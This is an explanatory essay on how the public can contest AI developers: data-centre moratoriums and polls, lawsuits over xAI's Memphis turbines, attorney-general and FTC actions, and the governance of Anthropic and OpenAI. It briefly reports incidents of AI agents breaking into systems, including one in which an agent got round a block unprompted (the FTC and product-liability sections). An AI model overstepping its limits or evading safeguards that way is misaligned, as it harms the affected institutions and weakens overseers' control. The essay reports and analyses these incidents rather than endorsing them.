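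Brookings argues that moratoriums can calm a community for a while but don't by themselves inform or protect it, and that they won't slow projects already under way. It wants officials to use the time to gather data and negotiate with companies, and it opposes long-term bans because broad ones could harm the digital economy. This is a good objection to a pause in which officials do nothing, but Charlotte used its moratorium to do much of what Brookings recommends. Without the moratorium, the city would have had to judge new applications under the old rules while it did that work.

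Lawmakers drafting a moratorium also have to decide whether it should cover the project that prompted it. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, but the governor vetoed it because it did not exempt a project with strong local support. A proposed moratorium in Pulaski County, Arkansas, would have exempted a planned data centre that would start at 150 megawatts and might reach a gigawatt. A supporter of the exemption said the company had already spent heavily in the county. The moratorium still failed, with eight of the ten votes it needed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Arkansas County's Data Center Moratorium Failed Over Vote Miscount* (2026). New York's governor acted without a legislative vote, using an executive order to pause state environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year.

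### What people object to

Pollsters have asked about local data centres in several ways. FOX 2 Detroit reports the figures from the Pew Research Center and Ohio Northern University, The Straits Times reports Quinnipiac's, and The New Republic reports those from Heatmap, a news site that covers energy and climate. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* gives the Wisconsin result.

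| Poll | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | They would not be comfortable with a new data centre in their area | About 60% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | They would oppose a new data centre in their community | 72% |
| Heatmap, August 2026 | They oppose data-centre development in their community | 75% |
| Ohio Northern, October 2026 | They oppose data-centre construction in their community | 55% |
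| Ohio Northern, October 2026 | They support legal restrictions and megawatt caps on the largest data centres | 57% |
| Wisconsin voters | The costs of data centres outweigh the benefits | 69% |

The differences in wording matter because someone can feel uncomfortable about a building without opposing it, and a person who thinks the costs outweigh the benefits might change their mind if the developer paid more of the costs. All but the last two rows concern the respondent's own area, where people often oppose things they accept elsewhere, such as prisons or wind farms. None of these results shows what people think of distant data centres or the training runs inside them.

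Ballot questions can be even less clear. The village board of Wrightstown, Wisconsin, approved a 60-word advisory question about whether the village should support utility services and "related municipal infrastructure improvements" for a large data centre. Voters said no by 1,033 to 151. The residents interviewed in NBC 26's *Village of Wrightstown voters say 'no' to data center development* treated the question as a vote on whether they wanted a data centre.

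Opponents of data centres most often cite electricity bills, water, noise and farmland. Brookings finds that some people also worry that AI will take jobs and that technology companies have too much power, and it describes data centres as the physical form of an industry they distrust. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from IHRB, an institute on business and human rights, argues that the revolt against data centres and the unease about frontier AI result from the same failure, in which a few companies make decisions for people who have little influence over them.

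Local objections to data centres and concerns about autonomous AI need different remedies. A developer can satisfy a resident who worries about bills by paying for its own power, and one who worries about noise by moving the cooling equipment. Neither change makes an autonomous system less likely to break into a hospital's network. The Illinois results suggest that the word "AI" made little difference to voters. Joliet's question mentioned AI, and almost 80 per cent voted no. Four townships in Madison County voted on data centres in general, and between 74 and 83 per cent opposed them. Five places are too few to prove much, but the results are consistent with most people voting on the building rather than on AI.

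Many data centres have little to do with frontier AI. WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026) notes that cloud computing still accounts for most of their work, although AI is the main reason for building new ones. A complete ban therefore blocks data centres for uses such as storing hospital data, as well as those for training AI.

### Whether refusals slow down AI

Local opposition stops individual projects. Heatmap counted at least 25 data centres that developers cancelled in 2025 after local resistance, four times as many as in 2024. Together they would have needed about 4.7 gigawatts, the capacity of five sites like Colossus 2. Such counts cannot prove that opposition was the cause, since developers also drop projects when they lack customers or power. Ottawa, for example, ended its contract with a data-centre developer before the November vote, but by then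 the developer had failed to submit agreements the city required.

Other projects change or move. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the land for Project Blue, a large data centre. Annexation would have given the project city water. The developer carried on at the same site, in the surrounding county, but switched to a cooling system that uses much less water, an improvement for a desert area. The refusal did not reduce the amount of computing that the developer planned.

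None of these cases shows a frontier developer cancelling or postponing a training run. Large companies plan many sites at once, and a campus that a council refuses today might not have opened for two years. If enough refusals made computing power scarce, the richest developers could best afford the higher prices, so local limits might leave even fewer companies in control of AI.

A bill proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would halt construction of AI data centres above 20 megawatts until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. Developers would then have a reason to accept safety rules in order to build. This would address a weakness of local votes, in which a town can reject a data centre but cannot offer to approve it in exchange for safer models. The bill has made little progress, and it could delay useful data centres for years if Congress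 failed to agree on a law.

### The case for building

President Trump has said that communities which reject data centres will become "backwards and poor". He and his supporters regard data centres as essential to staying ahead of China, and think local refusals let a small group veto a national interest. Industry groups stress jobs and property tax. Tax is the stronger argument for a small town, provided that officials have not given it away to attract the project. Data centres create few permanent jobs. Applied Digital hopes to employ 200 people at its $3 billion site in Harwood, or one for every $15 million invested, although construction temporarily employs more.

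After the November votes, companies offered to pay more of the costs they create. OpenAI promised on 5 November to cover the full cost of its electricity and infrastructure. Infrastructure for America, an industry group whose members include Vantage, published a "Good Actor Pledge" with seven commitments, including transparency and lower water use. Its spokesman argued that towns should regulate data centres instead of banning them. These promises are good news for residents who mainly fear higher bills, but they are voluntary. Brookings wants binding protection for electricity customers, and utility commissions are well placed to provide it.

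A community benefit agreement can make some promises enforceable. It is a contract that commits a developer to specific terms, such as local hiring, pollution limits or money for schools, usually in return for residents' support. IHRB favours these agreements because residents negotiate terms instead of only giving opinions, but it accepts that they depend on a community's capacity and bargaining power. A village with one part-time lawyer will struggle to negotiate with a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Bans and moratoriums can lead to more generous agreements because they make residents' threat to refuse credible.

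Critics of these agreements can point out that the people who sign them may not speak for their neighbours, and that a payment to a football club doesn't help a family living beside the generators. Voters in Perry, Ohio, chose a more public method: an ordinance whose terms anyone can read and which applies to every developer seeking certain tax breaks. It requires these developers to back their promises on jobs and tax revenue with financial guarantees, and limits the size and noise of projects that receive the tax breaks.

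Either method can set fair compensation for the burdens of living near a data centre, but residents get no say over the models a company trains there unless they negotiate for one. They could ask for notice of large training runs or for the publication of outside safety tests. The developer could refuse, however, and look for a town that asked only for money.

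## Courts, regulators and organised protest as ways to challenge AI developers

Residents who lose a planning vote, or never get one, can sometimes still challenge a project before a court or regulator that can change or stop it. In a lawsuit, the challenger chooses what to complain about, the developer has to respond, and an independent judge can change the result, whereas in a consultation the decision-maker writes the question and decides what to do with the replies.

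### Why voting is not enough

In *Republicanism* (1997), the best-known defence of contestation, the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that people are free only if nobody has unchecked power to interfere in their lives. An enslaved person with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could become cruel. By the same reasoning, a developer may be right to pause a dangerous training run and still leave everyone dependent on its goodwill.

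Pettit later compared voters to authors, who help write public policy, and challengers to editors, who can send back a text they did not write. People need both powers because a majority can overlook harm to a few. Challengers are entitled to a fair hearing, but not to a decision in their favour.

*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) applies Pettit's idea about governments to AI companies and sets out three requirements. First, people must be able to organise, because few can afford to fight a company alone and most existing appeal procedures handle only individual complaints. Second, power must be divided among people who can check one another. In one of the paper's examples, a drug company's production manager cannot overrule a failed quality test without the chief executive's signature. Third, challengers need information that does not come only from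 the company.

These requirements depend on one another. Australians exposed the unlawful Robodebt welfare scheme through complaints, a whistleblower, press coverage, class actions, an ombudsman and Senate inquiries, and no single one was enough. Such checks also slow decisions, including good ones, and companies can use them too. A developer with a large legal department may well contest a regulator's decision more effectively than the public can contest the developer's.

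### Suing over a training run

Someone who wants a US federal court to stop a training run they think is dangerous first needs standing, which is the right to bring a case. Under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), they must show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, trace it to the developer, and show that a court order would probably prevent or repair it.

For her fear to come true, the model must acquire a dangerous ability, someone must steal it or lose control of it, it must then attack a hospital, and the hospital must be hers. If each step had a 20 per cent chance once the previous one had happened, her own risk would be 0.16 per cent (0.2⁴). The total risk to the country could still be very large, but a court considers the risk to the person who is suing.

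Secrecy makes her case even harder. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and campaigners challenged a surveillance programme that they believed would record their calls. The Supreme Court ruled by 5 votes to 4 that their injury was not "certainly impending", partly because they could not show that the government would target their contacts. The programme was secret, so they had little way of finding out. Courts sometimes accept a "substantial risk" of harm instead, but the nurse knows nothing about the model and would struggle to prove even that. She could normally demand the developer's documents only after her lawsuit survived the first attempts to dismiss it.

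A plaintiff must also identify a law that the developer has broken. No federal law forbids training a dangerous model, and only California's attorney general can enforce the state's SB 53. Cohen and Suzor therefore argue that looser rules on standing would achieve little unless lawmakers also set limits on AI for judges to enforce.

American judges have good reason to require a concrete injury, because otherwise anyone who disliked a policy could ask a court to replace it. But the rule works badly when everyone shares a risk and the harm would be irreversible. The European Court of Human Rights partly solved this problem for climate change in 2024, when it let an association of older Swiss women challenge their government's climate policy, although it rejected the claims of four individual members. A similar rule for AI might let a qualified organisation sue on behalf of many people who each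 face a small risk. The Swiss case was against a state, however, and a claim against a private developer would need a different legal basis.

### The turbines that power Colossus 2

Pollution law removes most of these obstacles. xAI, now part of SpaceX, powers its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis partly with gas turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Under the Clean Air Act, a plant like this needs a permit and the best available pollution controls if it could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant a year. The Act also lets private citizens sue polluters, usually after 60 days' notice. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice on 13 February 2026 and sued 60 days later.

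According to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), xAI and a subsidiary installed 27 turbines without a permit between August and December 2025. Together the turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the threshold. One NAACP member, a nurse who rents a home less than a mile away, already breathes the emissions. She worries about asthma and wears earplugs at night because of the noise. She does not have to prove that the turbines have made her ill, because the Supreme Court accepted in *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000) that a reasonable fear of pollution can be an injury if it changes how people live.

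| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Mississippi's environmental regulator tells xAI that the turbines need no air permit |
| 14 April 2026 | The NAACP sues |
| June 2026 | The US Justice Department asks to join the case and have it dismissed |
| 19 October 2026 | The judge lets the government join but refuses to dismiss the case |
| 30 October 2026 | The judge refuses xAI's own request to dismiss it |
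| 30 November 2026 | The government asks for permission to appeal |

xAI relied on the state regulator, which had called the turbines "mobile" because they sat on trailers, and "temporary" because each would stay for less than a year. Judge Debra Brown ruled that this opinion did not bind her and that the turbines were not mobile sources, as Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports. She also rejected xAI's argument that citizen suits are unconstitutional because they hand the president's enforcement power to private groups. In her view, people who sue over harm to themselves are not exercising that power.

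The Justice Department called the data centre "a matter of paramount national security" and claimed the right to end the case, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). Brown replied that Congress had meant citizens to be able to sue even when governments chose not to enforce the law. Setty's *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (2026) reports that the government is now asking to appeal. If the government wins, officials who favour a project could stop people from challenging it. In *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig expects that even a limited victory might encourage the government to intervene in similar cases.

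The judge has not yet decided whether xAI must pay penalties. At the time of the October ruling, she had also not decided whether to halt the turbines while the case continues, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). Meanwhile, the number of turbines has grown from 27 to 69. The regulator says the ruling does not bind it because it is not a party to the case (La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*). It has, however, begun penalising the company for building at Southaven without water permits.

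xAI says that it will remove the temporary turbines by July 2027, when a permanent plant with a permit should replace them, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* (2026). So unless the judge stops them sooner, they may do their job for almost two years before they go. The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation. A single violation lasting a year could cost about $45 million, against the $20 billion that xAI plans to invest in Southaven, though the total would be much higher if the judge counted each turbine separately. xAI can fairly say that it followed the regulator's written advice, and judges may consider a polluter's good faith when they set a penalty.

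The dispute ended sooner at xAI's first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit Against Elon Musk's AI* reports that xAI had run as many as 35 turbines there, and that after complaints from the NAACP it removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15. The complaints probably helped, although xAI had always described some of those turbines as temporary. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports that Southaven residents have brought a separate class action over the noise.

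A court order against the Southaven turbines could slow xAI's development of AI. The first 27 turbines can generate at least 495 megawatts, about half of Colossus 2's estimated capacity. But xAI could restart them once it had permits and pollution controls, and the judge has no reason to consider what the company uses the electricity to train.

### State attorneys general

An attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, can often sue on the public's behalf without showing a personal injury. Attorneys general, not members of the public, are also generally responsible for making sure that a charity uses its assets for its stated purpose. OpenAI began as a charity, incorporated in Delaware and based in California. When it proposed in December 2024 to end the charity's control of its business, Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta, could investigate the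 plan and ask a court to block it.

OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with both offices. The attorneys general allowed a revised plan that October, subject to conditions. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee under the foundation can stop the release of a model, and OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to how it is governed.

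Critics, including the consumer group Public Citizen and a coalition of Californian charities, wanted the attorneys general to go much further and move the charity's assets to an independent organisation. They objected that the charity and the business had almost the same board members, so the charity was unlikely to overrule the business. The public also had no part in the negotiations. The criticism about independence is persuasive, but the attorneys general still won more than any private lawsuit had. They could do so because OpenAI had started as a charity and needed their consent. They had no comparable power over Google, Meta or xAI.

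Attorneys general can also use consumer law, which covers every company that sells to the public. On 14 October 2026, eight other states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. They allege that the company misled people about ChatGPT's safety and that the chatbot encouraged young users to harm themselves. They also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values (Geo News, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had introduced protections for different age groups and would keep improving them (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026).

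Of all the demands in these lawsuits, this one comes closest to letting a court limit what a developer trains. It is unlikely to succeed, because judges usually fit an order to the harm that the plaintiff has proved, and a chatbot's effect on teenagers has little to do with self-improving models. The states also rely on public nuisance, an old legal claim against anyone who unreasonably interferes with shared rights, such as public health. Courts disagree about what it covers. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court overturned a $465 million nuisance judgment against an opioid manufacturer, saying that the claim did not cover the sale of lawful products. A settlement may be the likelier way for the states to change OpenAI's conduct.

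### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, and against unfair ones that cause substantial harm consumers cannot reasonably avoid. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the agency subpoenaed both companies in October 2026, soon after its investigation of AI companies became public, for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. It reportedly also plans to question their top executives.

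The FTC's powers to get information from a developer go well beyond any that a member of the public has. But its investigation is confidential, and nobody outside the agency can require it to ask a particular question or bring a case. The FTC has not said whether it has found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). It generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of this law, but it can obtain an order that governs the company's conduct for years and seek fines if the company breaks the order.

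Doubts about the FTC's independence grew on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss its commissioners at will. Legal 500's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission* (2026) describes the ruling as removing the main legal protection for that independence. Cohen and Suzor warn that people who check a company need protection from arbitrary dismissal, and the same reasoning applies to a regulator. By April, only two of the five commissioners were left, both Republicans. President Trump has said he will "only encourage AI", and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sits on the White House's AI task force.

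Ferguson told senators in April that White House officials had not asked him to take up or drop any case, though he had discussed policy with them (Lima-Strong 2026, in *Transcript*). He also said that the FTC should not become an "all-purpose AI regulator". In his view, presidential control makes the agency more democratic, because voters can hold the president responsible for what it does. That argument is reasonable for general policy but less convincing for a single investigation, because voters do not know what the FTC has found and cannot tell whether a decision to drop the case was a favour to the companies.

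Ferguson has said that AI companies should be liable for harm caused by their products. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, he said that nobody blames a tool for doing what someone tells it to do. This reasoning fits a criminal who uses a chatbot better than it fits the Medicare breach, in which OpenAI's agent got round a block without being told to.

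### Treating AI as a product

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley have proposed classifying AI systems as products to make it easier for injured people to sue, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally which AI risks* (2026). A company can be liable for some product defects even if it took reasonable care, whereas someone injured by a service usually has to prove negligence. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product or a service.

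In seven lawsuits filed in California in November 2025, families accuse OpenAI of negligence, wrongful death and selling a defective product over ChatGPT's conversations with people who were suicidal or delusional (ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*). The AI LEAD Act, first introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would give such families a federal claim for defective design or inadequate warnings, and would also allow state attorneys general to sue.

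Liability can influence a developer's decisions before anyone is hurt, because the company has to consider what an accident would cost. Lawsuits can also make internal documents public, unless the parties settle confidentially. But liability is a weak deterrent for the largest risks, where the damage could exceed what the developer can pay. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its developer could pay at most $100 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company expects to pay only $1 billion, so it has too little reason to spend money on prevention. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers were willing to cover.

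Product liability might not cover the Hugging Face break-in or the Medicare breach, because it mainly covers products that a company supplies to others, and both incidents involved agents that OpenAI was using itself. The victims might have to prove negligence instead. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and Durbin is retiring, so Hawley will need a new Democratic partner.

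### Letters and marches

Employees and protesters can put pressure on a developer without any legal claim, but the developer does not have to respond. Employees have more influence than most protesters because developers depend on their work. In 2018, thousands of Google's staff signed a letter against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it removed that promise from its principles in 2025.

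Employees sometimes oppose the people meant to protect the public. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave unless he returned. Cohen and Suzor point out that the board gave in to pressure from employees and investors, although its job was to put the company's public mission ahead of profit.

In July 2026 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, and by September more than 1,300 had called on the US government to back an international slowdown. Any effect is hard to trace. Amodei and Altman both said in September that the industry should pace itself, but the Hugging Face break-in had already given them other reasons to say so. The White House did not take up the idea.

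On 21 November people marched through central London to call for better AI safety, as photographs published with Daly's article show. It is too early to trace any decision to the march. The British government and the AI developer Google DeepMind are both based in London, but neither is obliged to reply to the marchers. The government does, however, respond to any petition on the British Parliament's website that gathers 10,000 signatures.

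## Public influence inside AI companies

Courts and regulators usually deal with a developer from outside, after it has made a decision. The public could also influence a developer from inside, by advising it, being represented in its governance, or owning part of it. These arrangements transfer very different amounts of power, though companies tend to describe them all as giving the public a voice. One can compare them by asking who appoints the people involved, who can remove them, and which decisions they can affect.

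### Asking the public how models should behave

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments it called "Democratic Inputs to AI". The recipients tested ways to find out which rules people wanted AI systems to follow, including deliberative polls. OpenAI said at the start that the results would not bind it. In January 2024 it set up a small team called Collective Alignment to turn public input into instructions for its models.

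In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge chatbot answers to sensitive questions, and had compared their judgements with its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. People mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed with it, OpenAI rewrote some passages and left others as they were. The participants had some effect, but OpenAI picked the questions and decided which disagreements to act on.

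Anthropic ran its best-known experiment in public influence, Collective Constitutional AI, in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 Americans helped write a constitution for a chatbot on Polis, a website where people vote on one another's short statements and add their own. They wrote more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes. The researchers kept the statements that had support among people who otherwise voted differently and trained an experimental model to follow them. Only about half of the resulting principles overlapped with those Anthropic had written itself. In tests, the model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles and was about as capable.

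The exercise led to one change in a product, a principle about respecting disability rights that Anthropic added to the constitution for its Claude 3 models in 2024. In January 2026 the company published a much longer constitution, which its staff wrote with comments from outside experts. It had some reason not to rely on the public version, because participants got little briefing and some of their statements, such as that AI should be more convenient, are too vague for an engineer to use.

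Meta put more effort into informing people. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025) describes two of Meta's Community Forums, in which 1,500 people from six countries, including Brazil, Germany and India, discussed chatbots and AI agents. Participants received briefing materials, deliberated in small groups and questioned experts. They were open to many uses of chatbots, as long as users are properly informed. Siu helps to run the Stanford University laboratory that organised the forums with Meta, so she had good reason to mention any product that changed as a result, but she names none. She also writes that voluntary experiments are not enough.

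None of these exercises dealt with whether to start a training run, how to secure a model, or when to release one. Participants discussed how a chatbot should talk to its users, which has little bearing on a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. The participants held no office. The companies or their partners recruited them and could stop consulting them at any time.

According to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, and many said they wanted more time for life outside work. Such answers are useful to a company designing a product. But despite its size, the survey left out people who do not use Claude, who also bear the risks of its development.

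### Why employees found participation hard

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going public* (2023) draws on interviews with nine people who worked on public participation in commercial AI laboratories and three outside experts. The laboratory employees thought participation could make AI more useful to society, but they used it irregularly and had no shared standards for doing it well.

Consulting the public took a lot of time and money, and employees' managers had other incentives. Some employees were cut off from the teams that built the products, so the findings of even a good consultation might not reach anyone who could act on them. Commercial secrecy also made it hard to consult people about unannounced products. Employers cut the teams most likely to do this work. Meta dissolved its responsible innovation team in September 2022, and Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March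 2023.

Nine interviews cannot show how common these problems were, and the companies have changed a great deal since 2023. But competition, which explains much of the incentives and the secrecy, has grown stronger.

The researchers also found that participation is harder for general-purpose models, which have no single use to discuss. A hospital can ask patients about software that books appointments, but it is less clear what to ask them about a model that could be used for almost anything. This is less of a problem for questions about autonomy and security. A company could ask people how often they would tolerate an agent exceeding its instructions, or which test results should halt a training run, without knowing how customers will use the model.

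### Anthropic's trust and its flotation

Representatives, unlike advisers, hold votes. Anthropic has gone further than most companies in giving votes to people who do not profit from its success. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

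The public cannot enforce that purpose in court. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over whether the directors have struck the right balance, and at a listed company they need to own 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Anthropic thought this form of company insufficient because, as it explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the law lets directors consider the public interest but makes them accountable only to shareholders.

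Anthropic therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. In October 2026 the trustees included Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, according to CNA. The trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about AI's risks and choose most of the board.

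For years outsiders could not tell how much power Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had, because the company did not publish the agreement that governs it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that Anthropic would gain from publishing the agreement unless its terms were weak. As late as 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as opaque and its rules as undisclosed.

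Four days later Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus that American companies must publish before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The prospectus sets out five classes of shares, which NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains.

| Class | Who holds it | What its holders can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | General shareholder matters, with 49.9% of the votes |
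| F | Founder LLC, a company made up of seven co-founders | General shareholder matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | Almost nothing |

The founders' majority applies to "general" matters, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can therefore direct its 50.1 per cent. Anthropic tells investors that they cannot change the outcome of a shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote".

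Members of the public can therefore buy shares in Anthropic without gaining any real say in what it does, though they can still raise a subject at the annual meeting. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that Meta resisted shareholders who raised children's safety this way for years, then agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about it. The shareholders had identified a real problem but could not make Meta deal with it sooner.

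The founders' control may prevent shareholders who want quick profits from pushing the company to release a model before it is safe. Anthropic warns investors that it may give up opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. Someone who trusts the founders more than the stock market has reason to welcome the founders' control. But the founders keep that control even if their judgement is bad, and the public can't replace them.

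The public can't replace the trustees either. The founders helped choose the original trustees, and trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They may defend the public's interests well, but they do not have to explain themselves to the public or win its votes.

### If founders and trustees disagreed over a release

If Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to release a model that the trustees thought was too dangerous, they could advise him against it but could not dismiss him or order him to stop. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed in 2023 that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. NDTV Profit finds no such power in Anthropic's prospectus.

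The trustees would have to work through the board. If all four directors they chose opposed the release, those directors could outvote the other three and tell Amodei to hold the model back. A board can ordinarily dismiss a chief executive who refuses. However, someone would first have to bring the decision to the board. Kevin Frazier, the law scholar who proposed a citizens' council on AI constitutions, said he had not seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on releases (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

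The trust's directors might also disagree with the trustees. Directors must use their own judgement and consider shareholders' interests, so they cannot simply follow the trustees' instructions. If one of the four sided with the founders, the board would favour the release by 4 votes to 3. The trustees could then replace that director, but finding a successor takes time, and a company can launch a finished model in a day.

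An empty board seat would weaken the trust further. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, one of the trust's four board seats had been vacant since May as of 7 October 2026, and the company's rules let the chief executive, Amodei, break ties. If the board had split 3 to 3 over a release that week, Amodei would have decided whether it went ahead.

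If the trust keeps opposing the founders, they may also be able to overrule it with the employees' support. The blogger thezvi reads the prospectus this way in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left. If this reading is right, the trustees can stop a release only if the employees do not side firmly with the founders, and the trust will be weakest in the next few years, when Anthropic's co-founders expect AI to advance fastest.

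The opposite disagreement is easier to resolve. If Amodei wanted to hold back a model that the trust's directors wanted to sell, he could refuse to release it. The directors might eventually dismiss him, but they could hardly launch the model without the staff who run it. Either side can delay a release, but the founders can do so at once, while the trustees need the board to be united and act in time.

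The trustees also need to know when to object. Thezvi thinks they seem better suited to overseeing a company in general than to judging AI safety. Bernanke and Fontaine can assess whether executives are being candid, but they depend on others to explain a test of cyber abilities. Embedded evaluators could help if they reported to the trustees as well as to management.

### OpenAI's foundation and the lesson of November 2023

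OpenAI's rules are clearer about who can stop a release. The chief executive or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. But under the terms the attorneys general accepted in 2025, the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can halt the release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds, Stokel-Walker reports. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power of their own.

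It is less certain that the committee would use this power. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that people who sit on the boards of both the foundation and the business would find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, are more detached from the business. Kolter serves only on the foundation's board, and Christiano attends the business board's meetings without a vote.

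OpenAI's board used its powers once, when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but a revolt by staff and investors brought him back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The staff owned valuable shares in the company, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. The case shows that directors with full legal authority can lose if staff and investors are willing to leave. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about safety, had led to the dismissal, so the case doesn't show what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model.

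Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors at the time that the same thing could not happen at his company. His claim had some merit, because the trust only chooses directors and would be unlikely to dismiss a chief executive overnight. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had advised Anthropic on the trust's design, told TheWrap that she thought it could happen. If thezvi is right about the power to overrule the trust, Anthropic's rules in effect allow the outcome of 2023 to be repeated, because employees who side with the founders can now defeat the overseers by voting, without having to threaten to resign.

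A company could instead reserve board seats for people elected by an affected group. German law gives employees half the seats on the supervisory board of companies with more than 2,000 workers, although the chair, whom shareholders can choose, breaks ties. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), a review of the evidence by Simon Jäger, Shakked Noy and Benjamin Schoefer, found that such arrangements had small or no effects on wages and company performance. These findings should reassure investors who fear that outsiders on a board would ruin the company, but they also give some reason to doubt that a minority of seats would change what the company does.

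Electing directors to represent the general public would be harder than electing them to represent workers. A company knows who its workers are, but it has no list of the people an escaped model might harm, most of whom live outside the United States. A legislature could appoint public directors instead, but they might follow their party's wishes.

### The White House Accord and the Standards Authority

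Companies have also jointly promised to supervise themselves. In the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to set up internal safety controls, a board committee to oversee them and an outside auditor. Nobody can enforce these promises in court. In *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally*, published in The Business Times, a former UNESCO official called on Congress to make them legally binding.

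The accord may still influence the companies, since the president can embarrass a signatory or make its other dealings with the government harder. But that influence belongs to the president, who can also choose to overlook a broken promise.

In late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch their planned Standards Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). They were considering several well-known people for chief executive. The authority's standards would cover testing, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors, but the plan did not yet specify how it would enforce them. Stan relied on a report by The Information, a technology news site, which drew on unnamed sources, and details may have changed.

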